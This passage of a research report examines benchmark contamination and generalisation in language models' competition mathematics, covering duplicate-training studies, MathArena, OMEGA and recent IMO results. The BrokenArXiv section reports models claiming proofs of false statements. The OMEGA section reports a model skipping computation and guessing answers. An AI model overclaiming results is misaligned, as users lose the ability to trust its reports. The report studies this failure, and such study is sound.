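On MuSR, the model improved by about 20 points on stories whose duplicates it had trained on and by just as much on the others. Stored answers can't explain the gain on the others, so the model must have learned something about how these mysteries work that carried over to new ones of the same kind. It did no better than before on TrueDetective, another collection of mysteries.

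Spiesberger and colleagues call it shallow generalisation when training on duplicates of some items in a benchmark improves performance on its other items but not on related benchmarks. This is still generalisation in the statistical sense.

Exact duplicates of MBPP exercises, by contrast, raised the score by 16.6 points on the seen half and by only 2.4 on the unseen half, as one would expect if the model had mostly memorised solutions. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* describes a similar result in mathematics. The researchers trained small models, with up to 344 million parameters, on web text that contained copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Scores improved, which the researchers attributed to memorisation rather than generalisation. Further training on fresh data reduced the effect. Copied test items can therefore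 lead to memorised answers or to a skill limited to one benchmark, and only the score on the unseen half shows which has happened.

Spiesberger and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on the training texts that were closest to the benchmark items without being duplicates. Scores on MuSR and MBPP barely changed, and the score on ZebraLogic fell from 36.9% to 22.9%. This is good evidence that text on a similar topic isn't enough to produce the same gains. Part of the gain on MuSR may still come from the worked solutions, since a better teacher model led to larger gains.

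### Results that don't fit the pattern

Training on semantic duplicates of MBPP raised the model's score on HumanEval, a different set of Python exercises, from 55.3% to 67.0%, a larger gain than on either half of MBPP itself. *Soft Contamination and Local Generalization* (2026), an earlier draft of the paper, suggested that the varied alternative solutions had forced the model to generalise. Each score has a standard error of nearly four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

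Training on semantic duplicates hardly helped on ZebraLogic. When the researchers combined three changes in the duplicates, shuffling the clues, replacing categories such as colours with shapes, and paraphrasing the text, accuracy fell by almost nine points on both halves of the benchmark. They suspect that the combined changes made the training examples too different from the real puzzles. The model had also been trained on about half of ZebraLogic beforehand, so many of the "unseen" puzzles were not new to it.

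The exceptions matter because the evidence that the gains are limited to the benchmark comes from three control tests, two of which are weak. Olmo 3 scores 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, so the test may be too hard for the model to show any improvement. The control for ZebraLogic consists of science questions, and practice on logic grids is unlikely to help much with those. HumanEval, the control most like its benchmark, is the one on which the score rose. The experiments therefore show clearly that training on part of a benchmark can raise scores on the rest, but they are only weak evidence that the improvement ends there.

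### How much ordinary amounts of contamination matter

Fine-tuning a model on nothing but duplicates is an extreme case. To estimate a natural rate, Spiesberger and colleagues used the MBPP exercises, for which about 40% of the closest 0.1% of training texts were semantic duplicates:

0.40 × 0.001 = 0.0004

That is 4 duplicates of any given exercise per 10,000 training examples. They then trained two versions of three models, one on 10,000 ordinary examples and the other with 500 of those examples replaced by duplicates of half of the MuSR stories, four for each story. On the other half of the stories, the versions trained with duplicates scored 11.4 points higher for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Alibaba's Qwen3 and 11.4 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5. The abstract of the earlier draft gave gains of 13 to 19 points for this experiment.

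The Olmo 3 result is the least secure, because part of the gap appeared when the model without duplicates got worse late in training. The duplication rate is also open to question. Simple Python exercises have many natural duplicates, but the researchers found none for MuSR in Olmo 3's data. They duplicated 125 stories at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of all the training examples. A benchmark would need to be very popular, or very similar to common tasks, to reach that share by accident.

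### What carries over to Olympiad problems

The study didn't include Olympiad mathematics, and its models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. CodeForces is the benchmark closest to Olympiad mathematics in the study, since contest programming also requires an idea that isn't obvious from the problem. The researchers searched for duplicates of CodeForces problems but didn't measure how the duplicates affected scores.

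A new IMO paper may have fewer duplicates than these benchmarks, because the committees reject problems that somebody recognises and because hard problems had fewer duplicates even on CodeForces. But leading companies train on much more text than the sample from Olmo 3, and some developers deliberately generate large numbers of reworded or varied problems, which could make duplicates more common. Nobody outside those companies can tell which effect is larger.

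The unseen half of MuSR is more directly relevant. A new Olympiad paper is like that half, because the model hasn't trained on its problems but may have trained on many others from the same source. Because the paper is new, we can rule out memorised answers but not shallow generalisation. But one program wrote all the MuSR stories to a fixed plan, so the two halves are far more alike than two IMO papers. A skill that works for all of MuSR might therefore be much simpler than one that works for a new IMO paper.

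Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose a way to look for this kind of familiarity without access to the training data. They measure how much probability a model gives to the text of a test item, first alone and then after another item from the same dataset. With an unfamiliar dataset, the extra item usually helps, because it shows the model what such texts look like. With a familiar one, it adds nothing new and can disrupt the model's memory of the exact text. The contamination score is the share of items for which the model's confidence falls:

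score = (number of items with lower confidence after the extra item) / (number of items)

On models with public training data, the method almost perfectly separated datasets the models had trained on from newer ones. Zawalski and colleagues then fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects. The contamination score also became high for MMLU questions the model hadn't seen, rose slightly for other question-and-answer benchmarks, and didn't rise for unrelated books. This agrees with the MuSR result that a model can become familiar with a whole benchmark from part of it. The method needs about 100 items for a stable estimate, so it could be applied to a collection of old IMO papers but not to a single paper.

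### Testing models on fresh contests

The simplest protection against copied answers is to test models on problems that didn't exist when they were trained, as MathArena does. Its researchers take each new contest's problems from the official source, check them by hand, and run the models within hours or a few days, before a company could plausibly have trained on them. The public results include a warning for any model that was released after the contest.

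Balunovic and colleagues used the same approach to look for contamination in older exams, comparing each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. They used human contestants' results to allow for differences in difficulty. A model that matched the top tenth of contestants in 2025 should roughly match the top tenth in 2024. Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 exam than this predicts, and QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, scored about 40 points higher.

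The same comparison for HMMT, a less well-known contest, gave much smaller differences. This makes contamination a better explanation than a general change in what models find easy, which should have affected both contests. The comparison assumes that a test that is harder for people is harder for models to the same extent, so the sizes of the gaps are less certain than the pattern.

New problems can have older duplicates. The web search that found the Quora question also found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME problems from 2025, even though the exam is carefully vetted, and of 1 of the 30 HMMT problems. These were mostly easy problems that strong models would probably have solved anyway, and Balunovic and colleagues concluded that they didn't affect the overall results.

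*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later report on MathArena, gives results for spring 2026. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the AIME and HMMT, so those contests can no longer separate the best models. It scored 98% on the USAMO. On the previous year's USAMO, the best model released before the contest scored just under 5%.

GPT-5.5 appeared in April 2026, after all three contests, so under MathArena's rule its scores aren't guaranteed to be free of contamination. Its predecessor GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the same USAMO paper, and an increase from 5% to 95% is far larger than the 10 to 20 points by which contamination typically seemed to raise AIME scores. People also reviewed all the USAMO grades, and some graders' scores needed correcting. Gemini 3.1 Pro, as a judge, gave Claude Opus 4.6 66%, whereas the human reviewers settled on 47%.

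In another test, MathArena submitted solutions to the December 2025 Putnam competition for American undergraduates, and the official jury marked them. A DeepSeek model, run with additional software for writing and checking proofs, scored 86%, which would have placed it in the top three among human participants. The jury knew that an AI model had written these solutions.

New contest problems may not stay unseen, because later models can train on them. In August 2025, MathArena researchers collected 12 contest problems from that year that no model they tried had solved. The best score on these problems has since reached 80%. This may be real progress, but the problems and their solutions have been available long enough that newer models could have trained on them.

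### Taking problems from print

Researchers can also avoid leaked problems by using offline sources. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning*, took 350 Olympiad problems from printed Chinese magazines and textbooks. To test for leakage, they checked whether a model could predict the next five tokens exactly at several points in each problem and its answer. They repeated the test on reworded versions. A model that had memorised the original text should do much better on the original than on the rewording.

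The original wording gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B a relative advantage of 17.6% on the English problems, compared with 38.8% on PolyMath, a benchmark that includes problems from well-known contests. On the Chinese versions, the advantage was 3.4%, compared with 10.3% on PolyMath. These smaller advantages suggest that the printed problems had leaked less.

However, the check relies on familiar wording, so it has the same weakness as the filters. The English problems are new translations, so a model could have trained on the Chinese originals without recognising the English wording. The Chinese results address that case, but neither version would reveal a semantic duplicate. Printed problems also come from a contest tradition whose methods are widely available on the web.

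### Changing old problems

Researchers can also use altered copies of known problems instead of waiting for new contests. They change the names, numbers or conditions so that a memorised answer no longer works.

Two early examples concern GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) turned GSM8K problems into templates and filled in new names and numbers. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) had people write new problems of the same kind to create GSM1k. Balunovic and colleagues cite the GSM1k study as evidence that GSM8K had leaked into training data.

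Later benchmarks altered harder mathematics problems. *MATH-Perturb*, by Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), includes changes that look small but prevent the original method from working. Putnam-AXIOM varies the constants and variables in problems from the Putnam competition, and IMO-Bench includes reworked versions of Olympiad problems. The original experiments tested models from 2025 or earlier, so any weaknesses they found may not persist in the models that got full marks in 2026.

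Balunovic and colleagues object that an altered problem still relies on the same pattern of reasoning as the original. The original would often count as a semantic duplicate of its altered copy under the definition that Spiesberger and colleagues use. A model that does well on the copy didn't just recite an answer, but it may still have learned the method from the original. It has generalised to new details within a known problem, which is a smaller step than generalising to a new contest problem.

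### Why scores fall on altered problems

A lower score on altered copies doesn't have a single explanation, since different changes to the AIME problem about number bases could lower a model's score for quite different reasons.

| Version | What b must satisfy | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original: 17 divides 97, b > 9 | b + 7 divides 56 | 21 + 49 = 70 |
| New numbers: 15 divides 95, b > 9 | b + 5 divides 40 | 15 + 35 = 50 |
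| Extra digit: 17 divides 907, b > 9 | b + 7 divides 448 | Seven bases, with sum 915 |
| New condition: 17 divides 97, b > 5 | b + 7 divides 56, and the digits 7 and 9 exist | 21 + 49 = 70 |

The version with new numbers is about as hard as the original. If a model solves the original but answers 70 to the new version, it has probably memorised the original answer, because an arithmetic slip would rarely produce exactly 70.

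The extra digit makes the problem harder. In base b, 907 means 9b² + 7, so the solver has to divide a quadratic by b + 7, list the divisors of 448 and add up seven bases. A model that had never seen the original could easily do worse on this version. The difference between the two scores would then reflect the added difficulty as well as any memorisation.

The new condition, b greater than 5, can lead the person who alters the problem to write a wrong answer key. A program that only checks whether b + 7 divides 56 would also accept b = 7 and give 77 as the answer. But base 7 has no digit 7, so the correct answer is still 70. If the key gives 77, a model that answers 70 is marked wrong. Original benchmarks also contain such mistakes. Spiesberger and colleagues found errors in the solutions or test cases of 6 of the 427 MBPP exercises they worked with.

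Researchers can separate these explanations with a few controls. People who know neither version can attempt both, which shows whether the alteration made the problem harder. Experts can solve every altered problem without looking at the key, which exposes flawed ones. And a model that came out before the original was published can serve as a baseline, since it can't have memorised the answer:

effect of having seen the original ≈ (newer model's drop) − (older model's drop)

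Suppose a newer model scores 90% on the originals and 75% on the copies, while an older one scores 60% and 55%. The drops are 15 and 5 points, so about 10 points of the newer model's drop would be due to having seen the originals. This calculation assumes that the added difficulty lowers both models' scores by the same number of points. It works best when the two models have similar ability, because a strong model may find the extra steps easy while a weak one fails with or without them.

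### Altered statements that are false

MathArena's researchers have also tested recent models on statements that can't be proved. For a benchmark called BrokenArXiv, they took results from the abstracts of new mathematics papers, altered them to make them false, for example by reversing an implication, and asked the models to prove them. A model passes if it says that the statement is false or that it can't prove it, and fails if it claims to have a proof.

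| Model | USAMO 2026 | BrokenArXiv |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.2% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 37.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 16.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Pro | 60.7% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 4.5% |

The USAMO and the research papers cover different mathematics, so the two columns don't compare originals with copies. But the difficulty of the research can't fully explain the low scores. A model that understood none of it could pass every item by admitting that it had no proof, yet most of the models claimed to have one.

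Some failures could still come from flawed alterations, since a changed statement might still be true. The researchers reviewed the questions by hand to prevent this, and a few mistakes among 87 items couldn't account for scores below 20%. Marking was fairly simple because a judge only had to decide whether the model claimed to have a proof, without checking the mathematics.

Contest training may be one cause. When an Olympiad problem says "prove that", the statement is true, so a model that practises on such problems never has to doubt it. *Beyond Benchmarks* doesn't test this explanation. If it is right, the models had generalised to new true statements without learning to question whether a statement is true. GPT-5.5 scored 34 points higher than GPT-5.4 on the false statements but only 3 points higher on the USAMO, so the weakness can shrink a lot with little change in contest performance.

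## Harder versions, combined skills and new strategies

When a model solves a new contest problem, outsiders can't tell how far that problem is from its training data. Researchers can avoid this difficulty with controlled experiments, in which they train a model further on a small set of chosen problems, then test it on problems that differ from those in one known way. *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for such experiments in mathematics.

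It covers three kinds of difference, which they call axes. They adapted them from an account of creativity by the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden:

- Exploratory generalisation is success on harder versions of a practised problem.
- Compositional generalisation is success on problems that require two methods together, after practice on each method alone.
- Transformative generalisation is success on problems that look familiar but need a different kind of method, because the practised one fails or takes far too long.

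Sun and colleagues wrote 40 programs that each generate problems of one type and compute the answers. The problems cover arithmetic, algebra, combinatorics, number theory, geometry and logic puzzles, and require about as much knowledge as the AIME. Each type has a measure of complexity with several levels. For greatest common divisor problems, the measure is the number of digits, which rises from 4–7 at level 1 to 15–20 at level 3. For matrix problems, it is the number of rows in the matrix (a rectangular table of numbers).

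An axis describes how the test problems relate to the training problems, so one problem can belong to two axes. Counting the rectangles inside a regular 12-sided polygon is an exploratory test for a model trained to count them in an octagon. Sun and colleagues also use it as a compositional test for a model trained to rotate polygons and find letter patterns in words. Nobody outside the company that trained a model can therefore say which kind of generalisation an IMO problem required of it.

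### Counting words by cases and by subtraction

One of their examples of the transformative axis involves counting words, where a word is any string of letters. In the training problem, the solver must count the distinct 5-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's. The natural method is to split the words into cases by how many of each letter they use. The number of words in each case is 5! divided by the product of the factorials of the letter counts, so three c's and two a's give 120 / (6 × 2) = 10.

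| Letters used | Number of words |
|---|---|
| 3 c, 2 a | 10 |
| 3 c, 1 a, 1 t | 20 |
| 3 c, 2 t | 10 |
| 2 c, 2 a, 1 t | 30 |
| 2 c, 1 a, 2 t | 30 |
| 1 c, 2 a, 2 t | 30 |
| Total | 130 |

In the test problem, the letters are c, a and b, each available n − 1 times, and the words have length n. If n is 5, there are 18 cases. If n is 20, there are 228, and if n is left as a letter, the list has no fixed length. It is much easier to ignore the limits at first. With unlimited letters there would be 3ⁿ words, and the only ones that break the limits use a single letter n times. There are three of those, so the answer is

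3ⁿ − 3

which is 240 for n = 5.

Subtraction also solves the training problem, but clumsily. Of the 3⁵ = 243 unrestricted words, 11 have too many c's, 51 have too many a's and 51 have too many t's. No word breaks two limits at once, so 243 − 113 = 130 words remain. Both methods therefore work for both problems when n is a given number, and the solver has to notice which one suits the limits.

The "new strategy" in this example is new only compared with the problems in the experiment. Counting by subtraction is a standard technique that almost certainly appears in a language model's pretraining data. OMEGA also checks only the final answer, so a model could list the words for n = 2, 3 and 4, get 6, 24 and 78, and guess the formula without ever counting by subtraction.

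### What training achieved on each axis

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The standard training set had 1,000 problems from levels 1 and 2, though some runs also included harder levels.

Training clearly helped on the exploratory axis. *OMEGA*, Dziri's (2025) summary of the paper for the research institute Ai2, gives an average gain of 38 percentage points on new problems of the practised difficulty and 19 points on somewhat harder ones. The gains varied a lot between subjects. They were 61 and 53 points on logic grids, but 31 and 8 in geometry. The trained model still solved none of the harder problems about distributing letters among boxes.

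The gains also disappeared as problems got harder. When Sun and colleagues trained the model on levels 1 and 2, its accuracy on greatest common divisors at level 3 rose from 6% to 10%. Training on levels 1 to 4 left its accuracy at level 5 at the original 3%. But level 5 involves numbers with at least 25 digits. For two random numbers of that size, Euclid's algorithm takes about fifty divisions, which the model has to write out. The model could have learned the method and still almost never finish without a mistake, whereas IMO problems are seldom hard because of long calculations.

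On the compositional axis, the model improved greatly at the separate skills but hardly at all at combining them. For example, its accuracy on polygon rotation rose by nearly 70 points from 13%, while its accuracy on the two combinations that improved most rose by 8 and 15 points. To find the source of these gains on combinations, Sun and colleagues repeated the training with one or both skills replaced by others.

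| Skills combined in the test | Before training | After practising both skills | One skill replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix rank, letter probabilities | 30% | 38% | 35% or 29% | 12% |
| Polygon rotation, letter patterns | 5% | 20% | 10% or 7% | 2% |

The pattern suggests that the model was using the particular skills it had practised, since general practice at mathematics would have helped whatever the skills were. But these tests had only 20 to 50 problems, so a gain of 8 points means solving two to four more problems.

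Some of the combined problems also require more than the two practised skills. In one pair, the model practises finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the real roots of a polynomial. It then has to find the greatest common divisor of these two polynomials:

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1)

x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4)

The greatest common divisor is x² + 1, which has no real roots. The only real root of the upper polynomial is 1, and those of the lower one are 2 and −2, so a model that only looked for shared real roots would find none and wrongly conclude that the greatest common divisor is 1. To get the right answer, it has to factorise the polynomials or apply Euclid's algorithm to them, and neither skill is quite what it practised. Training did not improve performance on this pair, but that is weak evidence that the model cannot combine skills.

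Results were worst on the transformative problems. Accuracy on most of them stayed near zero after training. One setting improved by 10 points, but Sun and colleagues read the solutions and found that the model was still using the old method on versions simple enough for that method to work.

In another setting, training made the model worse. The practice problems asked for the rank of an ordinary matrix, which is the number of rows left after repeatedly removing any row that can be built from the others. The usual method, Gaussian elimination, repeatedly subtracts multiples of one row from another. The test problems used matrices with 1s and 0s in a chessboard pattern, which have only two different rows and therefore rank 2, whatever their size. The untrained model answered 70% of these correctly, and training lowered this by 30 points. Sun and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning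 had reinforced the practised method at the expense of alternatives.

These experiments are good evidence that brief training on a narrow set of problems doesn't produce flexible problem-solving in a small model. They are much weaker evidence about the systems that won medals, which are far larger and were trained on many kinds of problems.

### Why longer problems defeated stronger models

Sun and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini, four leading reasoning models of early 2025, without training them further. Their accuracy was close to 100% on the simplest problems and fell towards zero as complexity rose. Dziri reports that two or three extra reasoning steps could lower accuracy from 80% to almost nothing.

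Token limits are unlikely to explain the models' failures. For a typical problem at the highest level of the letters-and-boxes type, a short program needed 1,059 steps. At an assumed 20 tokens per step, that is about 21,000 tokens, well under the smallest limit among the four models, 128,000. The models' accuracy at this level was zero, and dozens of attempts per problem didn't help.

Occasional errors in individual steps could explain much of the fall. A model that carries out each step correctly 99% of the time would complete 1,059 steps without a mistake about once in 42,000 attempts. It would score about zero even though it was using the right method.

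To check this explanation, Sun and colleagues looked at DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on matrix rank, where the calculation is routine. They had o4-mini label each line of reasoning as a computation, a conjecture about the answer or something else. Computation fell from about 65% of the reasoning at level 1 to less than 40% at level 7, while conjectures became more common. One type of conjecture was that the problem might come from a source where the answer is 14. The model's computation steps were more accurate at the higher levels, so arithmetic slips can't be the whole explanation. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model tended to avoid tedious calculations.

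They also found that about 38% of wrong responses at the lowest level contained the right answer before the model rejected it. Both findings depend on another model's labels, and the one about computation covers a single type of problem.

Companies have since replaced all four models. There seem to be no published OMEGA scores for the models that got full marks on the 2026 IMO, so it is unclear how much of this weakness remains. A model's guesses also matter less when it can use a calculator or write a program, which the OMEGA tests didn't allow for.

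### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

The OMEGA results are part of a wider dispute about whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities. It rewards attempts that a model has already produced, so it may only make existing abilities more reliable. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for this view, using a measure called pass@k.

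Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem is correct, averaged over all the problems. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its pass@k on that problem is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a benchmark has just two problems, A and B. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning.

| Model | A, one attempt | B, one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@100 |
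|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | 93% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model does four times as well as the base model with one attempt per problem, but the base model does much better when each gets a hundred. This is because training concentrated the trained model's attempts on an approach that never solves B.

Yue and colleagues found this kind of reversal in several families of models, on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better when k was small, and base models overtook them when it was large. The base models could also plausibly produce the same reasoning as the trained models. The researchers concluded that the base model limits what reinforcement learning can achieve. Distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's written solutions, could add new patterns of reasoning.

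Results at high values of k can be misleading when a test checks only the answer. A program that guessed at random on AIME problems would have a pass@1,000 of 63%, so some of a base model's successes at high k may be luck. The analysis of the reasoning makes the conclusion depend less on those successes.

A deeper problem is that "already among the outputs" is a matter of degree. Suppose a proof requires 20 correct choices and the base model makes each one with probability 10%, so it writes the whole proof on average once in 10²⁰ attempts. If training raises the probability of each choice to 90%, the model succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Training has only made existing steps more reliable, yet nobody could in practice have obtained this proof by sampling the base model. Since reinforcement learning needs some successes to reward, it would have to raise these probabilities on easier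 problems first.

Several researchers have argued that the right kind of training extends a model's abilities. ProRL, a 2025 study by Liu and colleagues, reported that unusually long reinforcement learning expands the limits of a model's reasoning. Sun and colleagues describe the method as working best on tasks the base model struggles with at first, but their own results showed no such regular pattern. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a claim similar to ProRL's about training on a planned sequence of tasks.

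### Learning to combine skills

Experiments on combining skills show more precisely when reinforcement learning adds something. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, first released in 2025, Yuan and colleagues reported that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine simple skills it already has. *Select and Improve* (2026) qualifies this result.

Its tasks are chains of small calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. The whole numbers modulo 7 are an example, in which only the remainder after division by 7 counts. A chain with two parts might look like this:

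1. Evaluate 3x + 2 at x = 4. The result is 14, which is 0 modulo 7.
2. Find the y for which 2y + 1 equals that result. The answer is y = 3, because 2 × 3 + 1 = 7, which is also 0.

One experiment compared two models that could both do the separate calculations, but only one had also studied some worked examples of two-part chains. Both then practised on chains of three to five parts through reinforcement learning. The model that had studied two-part examples improved substantially on the longer chains, while the other didn't improve at all. In this experiment, reinforcement learning extended an existing ability to combine skills but didn't create it.

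This could simply be because the other model had no early successes to learn from, and a few worked examples may be enough to produce some. Yuan and colleagues may have got a different result because their models could combine skills to some extent from the start, but *Select and Improve* does not resolve the disagreement.

The comparison also helps to interpret OMEGA, in which Sun and colleagues rewarded their model only for using each skill separately. Developers who train a model on whole contest problems also reward it for combining skills, because most of those problems need more than one technique. OMEGA's poor results on combined skills therefore don't imply that a contest-trained model can combine only techniques it has seen combined. Other evidence had already made such a limit doubtful, because the possible combinations of techniques can far outnumber the training problems.

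Newer OMEGA experiments give mixed results. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) compares several versions of a model with about 7 billion parameters on 100 problems from each axis. On compositional problems, pass@32 was 56% both before and after ordinary reinforcement learning. It was 60%, only four problems more, with a method intended to keep the model's reasoning varied. On the transformative axis, the base model already solved 42 problems and every version failed on another 34, so only about 24 could show any difference between training methods.

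*Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) tests whether varied examples help. Before reinforcement learning, one copy of Olmo 3 was trained on 50,000 solutions chosen for their different strategies, and another on 50,000 similar ones. On problems that combine or change skills, the copy trained on varied solutions reached a pass@64 of 45.4%, compared with 39.4% for the other. However, both copies had been trained on other problems from the same harder set, so this test was easier than the original.

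These small models still fail on many problems that require a change of method, even with dozens of attempts. But the results no longer support the claim that reinforcement learning can't help models combine skills. Whether it helps seems to depend on what the model can already do and what the training rewards.

### Grinding out a proof in 2024

Real contest problems aren't labelled by the kind of generalisation they require, so people have to read the proofs to judge it. Before the 2025 IMO, Epoch AI described three things that hard problems demand beyond careful use of known methods: abstraction (deriving general truths about the subject), creativity (coming up with something that isn't a straightforward application of background knowledge) and depth (the number of steps).

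The hardest problem that any AI system solved in 2024 required much less of this than it seemed to. In Problem 6, contestants had to prove that every function with a given property also has a second one. Almost none managed it. People usually solve it by proving a series of general facts, starting with the fact that the function never takes the same value twice. AlphaProof instead applied the given property repeatedly until it had a long, tedious proof by cases. None of the seven solutions in the official grading guide looks like AlphaProof's.

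Lean had checked the proof, so it was valid and deserved full marks. But it shows that we can't tell from a score whether a solution used a new idea or pushed a familiar method very far. Epoch AI suspects that most mathematicians would consider this kind of grinding a dead end for most interesting problems.

AlphaProof failed on problems 3 and 5 of the same contest, both combinatorics problems that Epoch AI saw no way to solve through laborious but routine work. The Epoch AI author later gave problem 5 to o4-mini 100 times, and the model never solved it. A model that could solve it 3% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of failing all 100 attempts.

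What counts as creative also depends on what the solver knows. One problem on the 2025 USAMO was related to Gabriel graphs, a specialised topic few contestants would have come across. Several models recognised the connection, but it didn't lead them to a solution. If such knowledge does help a model solve a problem, the model may be recalling a step that a student would have to invent.

### Five direct solutions and one missing idea

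After the 2025 contest, Epoch AI read the proofs that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published and found little that was new in kind. Problem 3, the hardest one their models solved, was about functions f on the positive integers such that, for all a and b,

f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a)

Contestants had to find the smallest constant c for which f(n) is never more than cn. The answer is 4.

The obvious first step with such a condition is to substitute particular numbers. Setting a and b both equal to n shows that f(n) divides nⁿ. Primes are a natural choice next, and they lead to two cases: either f(n) = n for every n, or f(r) = 1 for every odd prime r. In the second case, setting a = n and b = r shows that f(n) divides rⁿ − 1 for every odd prime r. If r divided f(n), it would also divide rⁿ − 1, which is impossible because r divides rⁿ. So f(n) has no odd prime factors and must be a power of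 2. The models followed the same path as human solvers, with small variations.

Problem 1 was more revealing, although it was the easiest for people. Contestants had to cover a triangular array of points with n lines and determine how many of the lines could be "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. The key step is to show that when n is at least 4, one of the lines must run along a side. Removing that line leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so only the case n = 3 has to be solved directly. Epoch AI says that both models proved the key step with paragraphs of algebra, while a human solution needs one sentence, and attributes the difference to the models' lack of spatial intuition.

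Readers differed in how they saw these proofs. One reader, in the discussion around *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator*, found OpenAI's solution very human and Google's less intuitive but neater. The neatness made them slightly suspicious that Google's training data had included an equivalent problem. Judgements about creativity are evidently less reliable than judgements about whether a proof is correct.

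Epoch AI concluded that the real achievement was reliability, because each model could submit only one solution per problem and still solved five problems without logical errors. This is expected if training mainly makes existing abilities more reliable. A UCLA professor claimed that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five problems with special prompting and no extra training, though nobody had independently confirmed this.

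The tiling problem, which neither model solved, demanded abstraction, creativity and depth all at once. The smallest interesting case already shows the difficulty. On a grid of 4 by 4 squares, the obvious choice is to leave the diagonal uncovered. Three tiles then cover the squares above it and three cover those below, so the total is six. The arrangement below needs only five. Each letter marks a tile and each dot an uncovered square:

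```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

On the full 2025 by 2025 grid, the diagonal pattern needs 4,048 tiles, while the best arrangement needs 2,112. A solver has to give up the obvious pattern, find a much better one and prove that no arrangement uses fewer tiles. Epoch AI knew of no language model that found even the right number, though an OpenAI researcher said the company's model recognised that it had no correct solution.

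Epoch AI considered the contest uninformative because it had no problem of intermediate difficulty, between the five that the models solved and this one.

### The hardest problems of 2026

The 2026 contest was a better test. In Cline's results, the median human contestant scored zero on problems 3 and 6, as did GLM 5.2, one of the weaker models, although it got full marks on problems 1, 4 and 5. Claude Opus 5 solved both hard problems in all four attempts. The published results include marks but don't describe how the models' proofs work, so we can tell what the problems required only from the human solutions.

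In Problem 3, two players share a stick of length 1. Liu marks up to n points on it, then Xiang marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing pieces, with Liu first. The task is to find the largest share Liu can guarantee.

If n is 1, Liu should mark the stick so that the parts are 1/3 and 2/3 long. Xiang can cut the longer part in half, which gives three equal pieces, and Liu gets two of them. No other cut leaves Liu with less, so the answer for n = 1 is 2/3.

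A natural approach for Xiang is to take the two longest pieces at each step and either halve the longer one or cut it so that one part matches the other piece. Chen describes this as a common failed strategy and gives a stick with five segments on which every version of it fails. His successful solution considers all the segments together:

1. Liu's n marks create n + 1 segments, which form 2ⁿ⁺¹ different subsets, including the empty one.
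2. The total length of each subset is between 0 and 1. With so many totals in that range, two of them must differ by at most 1 / (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).
3. Xiang removes any segments the two subsets share, then cuts the rest so that nearly all the pieces form equal pairs.
4. The players get one piece from each pair, so Liu's lead is at most the small difference between the two subsets.

Liu can secure exactly this lead by making each segment twice as long as the one before. Since the shares add up to 1, Liu's share is half of 1 plus the lead, or

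2ⁿ / (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1)

This is close to what OMEGA calls a transformative problem. The natural method of improving the position step by step fails, and the solver has to count subsets instead. Step 2 uses the pigeonhole principle, which is among the best-known techniques in contest mathematics, but nothing in a game about cutting sticks obviously suggests it.

The sequence in Problem 6 begins with any whole number greater than 1. Each later term is the smallest larger number that shares a factor greater than 1 with every earlier term. If the sequence starts at 15, it continues 18, 20, 24, 30, 36, 40, 42, 45 and so on. Contestants had to prove that every such sequence repeats its pattern of steps.

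In this example, the terms are exactly the numbers from 15 onwards that are divisible by 6, 10 or 15. Whether a number belongs depends only on its remainder when divided by 30, so the pattern repeats every 30 numbers, with eight terms in each cycle. The factor 7 in 42 makes no difference, because 18 already imposes every restriction that 42 would.

The main step is to prove that primes above the square of the first term never matter. Suppose a term equals p × c, where p is such a prime, and let q be a prime that the term shares with the first term. Since p is so much larger than q, at least one number in the list c, qc, q²c and so on falls between the first term and p × c. That number already belongs to the sequence and has no prime factors that p × c lacks, so p × c adds no new restriction. Only finitely many primes then matter, and the pattern must repeat.

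Some of the coordinators tried to prove a more abstract version about sets of primes, without using the size of the numbers, but Chen points out that this version is false. So a solver had to move from the numbers to their prime factors while keeping the one fact about size that the proof depends on.

Both problems cover infinitely many cases, so the models can't have solved them by checking cases one by one. The problem AlphaProof solved in 2024 did too, but AlphaProof's proof was still laborious. Someone would have to read the 2026 proofs to find out whether the models used ideas like Chen's or a longer method of their own.

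## From competition problems to research mathematics

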